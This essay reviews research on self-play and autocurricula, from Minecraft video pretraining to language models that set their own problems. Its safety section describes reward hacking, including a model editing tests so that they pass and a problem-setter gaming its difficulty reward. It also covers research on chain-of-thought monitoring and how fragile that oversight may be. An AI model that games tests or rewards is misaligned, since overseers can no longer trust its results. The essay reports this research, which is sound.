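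The researchers called the study "partial work" and plotted only one run for each condition because a run took 21 days on 32 GPUs, though they found that results varied little between runs. The rise from 17 items to 82 is still large, and it shows that an agent can get a curriculum suited to its own progress without a rival. But the learning-progress curriculum only used that progress to choose among 107 tasks that people had listed, whereas in hide-and-seek, a hider's new fort made the seekers' task harder in a way nobody had written down.

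Kanitscheider and colleagues shared Baker's doubt about learning from human examples. They warned that an agent that only imitates can hardly go far beyond the best demonstrations it has seen. The next Minecraft project still used imitation as a first step.

### Learning from videos of people

Pretraining means training a model on a large amount of general data, usually made by people, before adapting it to particular tasks. Language models had made the method famous. They learn to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, and what they learn makes later training much easier. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) applied the method to acting in Minecraft.

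A video of somebody playing Minecraft doesn't record which keys the player pressed or how the mouse moved, so a model can't learn to predict actions directly from it, as a language model learns to predict the next word from text. The team therefore paid people to play while software recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an "inverse dynamics model", which infers the action at each moment of a video. The model can use the frames before and after that moment, which makes inferring an action much easier than deciding what to do next. If the character is in the air a moment later, for example, the player probably pressed jump. On recordings held out for testing, the model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements. Later tests suggested that about 100 hours of recordings would have been enough.

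The team then searched the web for Minecraft videos, discarded unsuitable footage and used the model to label the remaining 70,000 hours or so with actions. They trained a policy with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on this labelled footage. It learned to predict the player's next action from the frames so far, a form of imitation called behavioural cloning. Training took about nine days on 720 GPUs.

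The resulting policy was trained without rewards, yet it could chop down trees, make planks, swim and hunt. It still played poorly, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, against 5.44 for the paid players. A crafting table is an early step towards most of the game's technology, and a proficient player needs about 50 seconds to make one. After further training to imitate people building simple houses, the policy made 213 times as many tables and began to make stone tools.

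Finally, the researchers used RL to train the policy to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They rewarded it for each item it obtained along the way, so this stage followed a hand-written sequence of goals. To reduce costs, they used a smaller version of the policy, with about 248 million parameters.

They also ran the same RL on a policy with no pretraining, and it earned almost no reward in about 1.3 million games. The policy played with a simulated mouse and keyboard, choosing an action 20 times a second, and breaking off one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A policy that attacks at random half the time has a (1/2)^60 chance of doing this, about one in a billion billion. Over the roughly 14 billion frames of the experiment, it would have less than one chance in 80 million of getting a single log, even if it faced a tree throughout. RL therefore had almost no rewarded behaviour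 to strengthen. By contrast, a policy that has learned from people to keep attacking, and does so with 99% probability at each step, completes the 60 steps about 55% of the time.

The 2021 agent had learned to collect logs and much else without human examples, but it made only five decisions a second and had shortcuts for attacking and crafting. These simplifications removed much of the difficulty.

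An agent trained with RL from the general video policy learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but never to smelt the iron. The best results came from a policy that had also imitated videos of the early part of the game. After RL, it made iron pickaxes in more than 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Baker and colleagues reported that it was the first computer agent to make diamond tools in Minecraft. People given the same goal made iron pickaxes in 57% of games, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

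While the agent was learning to chop wood through RL, it had no immediate use for what it had learned from people about furnaces, and ordinary training would have overwritten that knowledge. The researchers therefore penalised it for moving too far from the pretrained policy's behaviour. Without the penalty, the agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

### What changed, and why

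Human players now supplied the starting skills that agents were meant to discover through competition. The seekers of 2019 had discovered ramps by accident, whereas the Minecraft policy had learned from about 70,000 hours of human play before it earned its first reward. An opponent would not have solved the problem of the 60 attack actions either, because competition can only reward behaviour that agents already sometimes produce. Pretraining plays a similar role to the starter reward that Bansal and colleagues gave their wrestlers, but it covers far more skills, and nobody has to write a reward for each one.

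The Minecraft work of 2022 set aside the first of the three claims in Baker's earlier remarks, that competition can replace hand-written lessons. It had no competition, and its rewards were based on a list of items that people had written. It gave more support to the second claim, that skills learned in one setting will be useful in another. The hide-and-seek agents had gained little advantage on new tasks from their earlier training, whereas the policy pretrained on video made progress where RL from scratch had failed. The comparison isn't quite fair, since every test of the video policy took place in Minecraft. The policy also could not take instructions, although early experiments with video captions made it slightly steerable. But it used an ordinary mouse and keyboard, and OpenAI presented it as a step towards agents that can use computers in general.

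Jeff Clune, a co-author of both Minecraft papers, explained the team's reasoning on the TalkRL podcast in March 2023. Researchers had usually tackled hard exploration problems by inventing better exploration methods, such as intrinsic motivation. The team decided to copy what had worked for language models and learn from the internet first. Clune gave Baker much of the credit and said the idea came out of a conversation between them. He also said the project took about a year and a half, which puts its start around the beginning of 2021, soon after Baker's paper on social dilemmas.

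Clune was comparing pretraining with other methods of exploration and did not mention competition between agents. The Minecraft paper also does not explain why Baker moved away from multi-agent training, so his reason can only be inferred from the order and content of the projects. The most likely explanation is that competition had needed very many games to produce skills that transferred poorly, while video was a ready source of skills that people had already worked out.

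The change doesn't necessarily mean that Baker had given up on open-ended learning. Clune had not, and he told TalkRL that human data could let agents "catch right up to where humans are" and then go further. Baker's StarCraft example from 2020 followed the same order, with human games first and self-play afterwards. The Minecraft team borrowed a penalty from DeepMind's StarCraft work to keep their agent close to its pretrained behaviour. They did not add self-play, so the project did not test whether competition could take an agent beyond the people it had learned from.

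## Since 2023: Baker moves to safety while others apply self-play to language models

By the end of 2023 Baker was working on AI safety. In The Neuron's podcast episode *OpenAI Researcher Explains How AI Hides Its Thinking (w/ OpenAI’s Bowen Baker)* (23 January 2026), he went through real examples of reward hacking and introduced the "monitorability tax", which means giving up some of a model's performance for safety and transparency.

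Baker's move to safety does not imply that competition had failed as a route to intelligence, since someone who still expected self-improving systems would have more reason than most to worry about them. But the move does not show that he still holds his 2019 view either.

Baker's safety work concerns models that people cannot easily check. One project, on weak-to-strong generalization, tested whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's judgements can outperform the weaker model. People will be in the weaker model's position if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Baker then worked on monitoring the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), checking the CoT for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only what the model does. OpenAI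 now monitors CoT on its largest training runs. In a 2025 talk, *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, Baker warned that this oversight may prove fragile as models grow and training methods change.

Some of the misbehaviour is reward hacking. A model that earns reward when a program passes its tests can repair the program, or it can edit the tests so that they pass. Both earn the same reward, just as the hiders in hide-and-seek earned the same reward for making ramps vanish as for locking them. The resemblance is close, though the comparison is an inference and not Baker's own. Supervisors have an advantage with language models, because a model may write down that it is going to change the tests, whereas OpenAI's researchers had to watch the hiders and notice that something looked odd.

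### More games, and no reward at all

Other researchers kept testing the idea that Baker had left behind. OpenAI had hoped in 2019 that more varied environments would make skills easier to reuse, and DeepMind tried this on a large scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Its agents trained in XLand, a simulated 3D space in which a program generates both the worlds and the multiplayer games played in them. DeepMind trained populations of agents with RL over successive generations, each of which learned from the best agent of the one before. The final agents showed some competence across most of the tasks held back for testing, without ever having seen a human demonstration. This is better evidence of transfer than the five tests of 2019, although the new tasks were still within XLand.

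In a study led by Aaron Walsman, a group at Harvard's Kempner Institute went further and removed the reward. John (2026) describes it in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* Tens of thousands of agents, each with a small neural network, live on a grid where they need food and water. Those that gather more have more offspring, whose networks differ from the parent's by random mutations. Nothing else changes an agent's behaviour. The agents therefore evolve, whereas Baker had said that hide-and-seek was not evolution.

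When food lay far from water, agents with good sensors, such as a built-in compass, reliably evolved to make long trips between them. Sensor quality also affected whether agents evolved the ability to fight. In small worlds, bad luck or a harmful mutation sometimes wiped out useful behaviour after it appeared, while larger populations had time to recover. This gives some support to Baker's suggestion in 2019 that thousands of agents might achieve more than a handful could. But walking between food and water is a modest skill, and Walsman does not present the method as a way to engineer AI systems soon. He hopes for behaviour like an octopus's or a bird's, but does not know how large a world that would take.

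### Competition on top of human knowledge

The language-model experiments of 2025 and 2026 start with models that have already learned from people, as Clune had suggested. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), from Clune's group, used Car Tag, a game in which a fast pursuer that turns slowly chases a slower evader that can turn at will. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote each player's policy as a computer program.

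A game lasts up to 1,000 steps. If the pursuer catches the evader at step n, the evader scores n/1000 and the pursuer 1 − n/1000, so a catch at step 300 gives the evader 0.3 and the pursuer 0.7. In the simplest version, GPT-4o received both players' programs and the score, rewrote one program, and then did the same for the other. A more elaborate version kept a collection of programs. A new program was added if it was unlike the others. Otherwise, it replaced the most similar program only if it performed better. Each run continued until there were 250 programs per side.

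GPT-4o used methods from many areas of computer science. Some pursuers searched through possible future moves, and some evaders predicted the pursuer's path from its past positions. The best programs matched or beat the human-written ones used for comparison, although the differences were not statistically significant. In the most informative comparison, GPT-4o received an old program and wrote a new one without ever seeing a score. The evaders it wrote this way were weaker, but the best pursuers were also better than two of the human-written ones. Dharna and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had already learned the relevant methods from textbooks and public code; if so, competition could add little in this game.

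In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether competing at games makes a language model better at anything else. One model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple poker game and a negotiation game, writing out its reasoning before each move. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, and both get 0 for a draw.

Some seats are better than others, so the training program subtracts the recent average for that game and seat from each result. If the first player in tic-tac-toe has been averaging 0.2 and the second −0.2, a win counts as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the first player and 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2 for the second. Without the correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores outside the games fell.

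With the correction, self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 34.0 to 44.5 on eight tests of mathematics and academic knowledge. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7. Liu and colleagues also trained a copy against a fixed opponent, one of Google's Gemini models. That copy's win rate rose from zero early on to 62.5% by step 384, but its progress levelled off once it had found weaknesses to exploit. In self-play, the opponent kept improving too, so the model's win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself stayed between 50% and 53%.

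The hide-and-seek agents had gained little on new tasks, so this is much stronger evidence that skills from competition can be useful elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of its late games and 71% of its mathematical solutions, which suggests that it learned from play to apply what it already knew more carefully. It probably did not learn any mathematics from the games. A model that already had extensive training in reasoning improved much less, from 60.4 to 61.8.

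### How much of the gain comes from self-play

SPIRAL depended on three human-written games, so adding variety raised the "problem problem" again. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the games. They cite the hide-and-seek paper for the idea that self-play provides its own curriculum. People supplied three templates with fixed code for rewards and hidden information, and the model filled in the rules. A second model independently programmed the same rules, and the researchers rejected any game in which the two versions produced different outcomes. This gave them 26 new games and, with the original three, 336 variants.

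Qwen3-4B-Base first learned by imitating a model eight times its size that was playing these games against itself, and then through its own self-play. Imitation raised its average on 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play raised it to 64.9. Imitation therefore accounts for 17 of the 19.4 points gained. On three other models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

The games were not essential to the imitation stage either, since the same teacher's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems brought the student's score to 60.8. When the student copied the teacher's moves without the reasoning, its score fell to 28.8, well below its starting score. The gains came mostly from the written reasoning of the teacher, a larger model that had gained its ability from earlier training.

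These results also make SPIRAL's comparison with imitation look less favourable to self-play. Li and colleagues trained the same small model to imitate the same teacher on SPIRAL's three games, and its score rose by 15.1 points, compared with 5.7 in SPIRAL. The two studies used different tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but imitation can probably improve the model more than it did in SPIRAL.

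OpenAI's hope that variety would help has more support. With the amount of training data held constant, the student scored 59.1 after imitating play from four families of games and 63.5 after imitating play from 23. Variety might matter because self-play that rewards only the final result tends to teach tricks specific to one game, according to *Stratagem* (2026).

### Models that set their own problems

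Another way to keep the challenge growing is to have a model invent problems for itself. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this without questions or answers supplied by people, by giving one model two roles, proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The solver then sees only part of this and must predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that fits several examples.

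The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer receives 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. If the solver gets a problem right in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and if it succeeds in six, the proposer receives 0.25. The proposer's reward is highest for problems that the solver can only just manage, reaching 0.875 for one success in eight, although Zhao and colleagues describe the rule as favouring moderate difficulty.

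A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of its size had scored 48.6 after training on about 57,000 problems that people had selected. The new model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it was trained only on programs.

"Zero" in the title means that no data was added after pretraining, and the benefit depended heavily on what the model had already learned. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tasks like those in training, the smallest seemed to stop improving, while the other two were still improving after 200 steps. Llama 3.1, a model from another family, gained 3.2 points from self-play and 4.5 from training on human-selected problems.

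In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) examined whether Absolute Zero had taught its models anything new. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single try, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. The self-play models did better with few attempts, but the original models did as well or slightly better with many. Training therefore seemed mainly to have made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

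Chae and colleagues add a formal argument that self-play cannot find solutions to which the original model assigns zero probability. In practice a language model assigns some tiny probability to almost any text, so the limit depends on how many attempts a researcher can run. The untrained Minecraft policy faced the same obstacle with its 60 attack actions.

### Why the problem-setter stops helping

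Longer runs exposed a weakness in the proposer. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes rapid early gains followed by instability or collapse, as proposers drift towards trivial or impossible tasks. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the proposer stops producing usefully different problems early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving, and that standard measures of variety in wording miss this. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once nothing learnable is left, further training amounts to the model copying itself. Trivial problems fail the novelty requirement in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, and impossible ones fail its learnability requirement.

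In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues traced the plateau to reward hacking by the problem-setter. They tried to solve as many as possible of 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. When they rewarded the problem-setter only for difficulty, it learned to write long, contorted statements. Eventually, more than 80% of its problems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the theorems on the list. The solver could prove many of these problems, but doing so helped it little with the theorems on the list.

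They addressed this by adding a third role, the guide. For each unsolved theorem, the problem-setter writes a simpler related problem, and the guide scores it from 0 to 1 for relevance and clarity. The problem-setter's reward is the solver's failure rate multiplied by the guide's score. The problem-setter gets no reward for problems that the solver never solves or that are among the easiest 30%. For example, if the solver fails six of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 for a problem the guide scored 0.8, and 0.15 for one it scored 0.2.

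Based on a curve fitted to the results, this method would eventually solve 67.1% of the theorems, about 7% more than ordinary RL would on the same list. The method also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary RL never solved, though with twice as many attempts. This suggests that a good supply of practice problems can extend what a model can solve. Bailey and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model overtook one with 671 billion, but the small model had made millions of attempts at these theorems during training, while the large one had four tries at each.

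Removing the guide lowered the fitted ceiling only to 65.5%. When Bailey and colleagues also stopped showing the problem-setter the unsolved theorems, self-play did no better than ordinary RL. That version is the closest to a pure autocurriculum, in which the two roles have only each other to adapt to, and it produced many hard problems that did not help. Most of the benefit came from the list of theorems, which is based largely on mathematics problems written by people.

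The guide also needed human attention. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the problems it produced, and revised the guide's instructions whenever they found a new kind of flaw. Wu and the hide-and-seek team had revised the physics of their arena in much the same way. The guide did not learn during training, but Bailey and colleagues expect it would need to for the hardest problems.

### The leading models of 2026

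Public accounts of how the leading companies train their models emphasise methods that do not require an opponent. Bob McGrew, who helped to conceive the hide-and-seek project and later led research at OpenAI, said in Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that he expected every laboratory to concentrate on reasoning that year. He singled out the ability to use tools while reasoning as the most interesting advance between two of OpenAI's models. When OpenAI studied how readable its models' reasoning remains, it varied the amount of pretraining, RL and computation spent on each answer.

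AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, comes closer to self-play. As Bailey and colleagues describe it, a Gemini model invents practice problems for the solver but does not learn from the results, so only the solver adapts. In their own experiments, a fixed problem-setter of this kind beat ordinary RL but did worse than one that learned, because the solver soon mastered all the problems the fixed one could produce. Developers do not publish full training recipes for their strongest models, so it is unclear whether competition between agents contributed to those of 2026.
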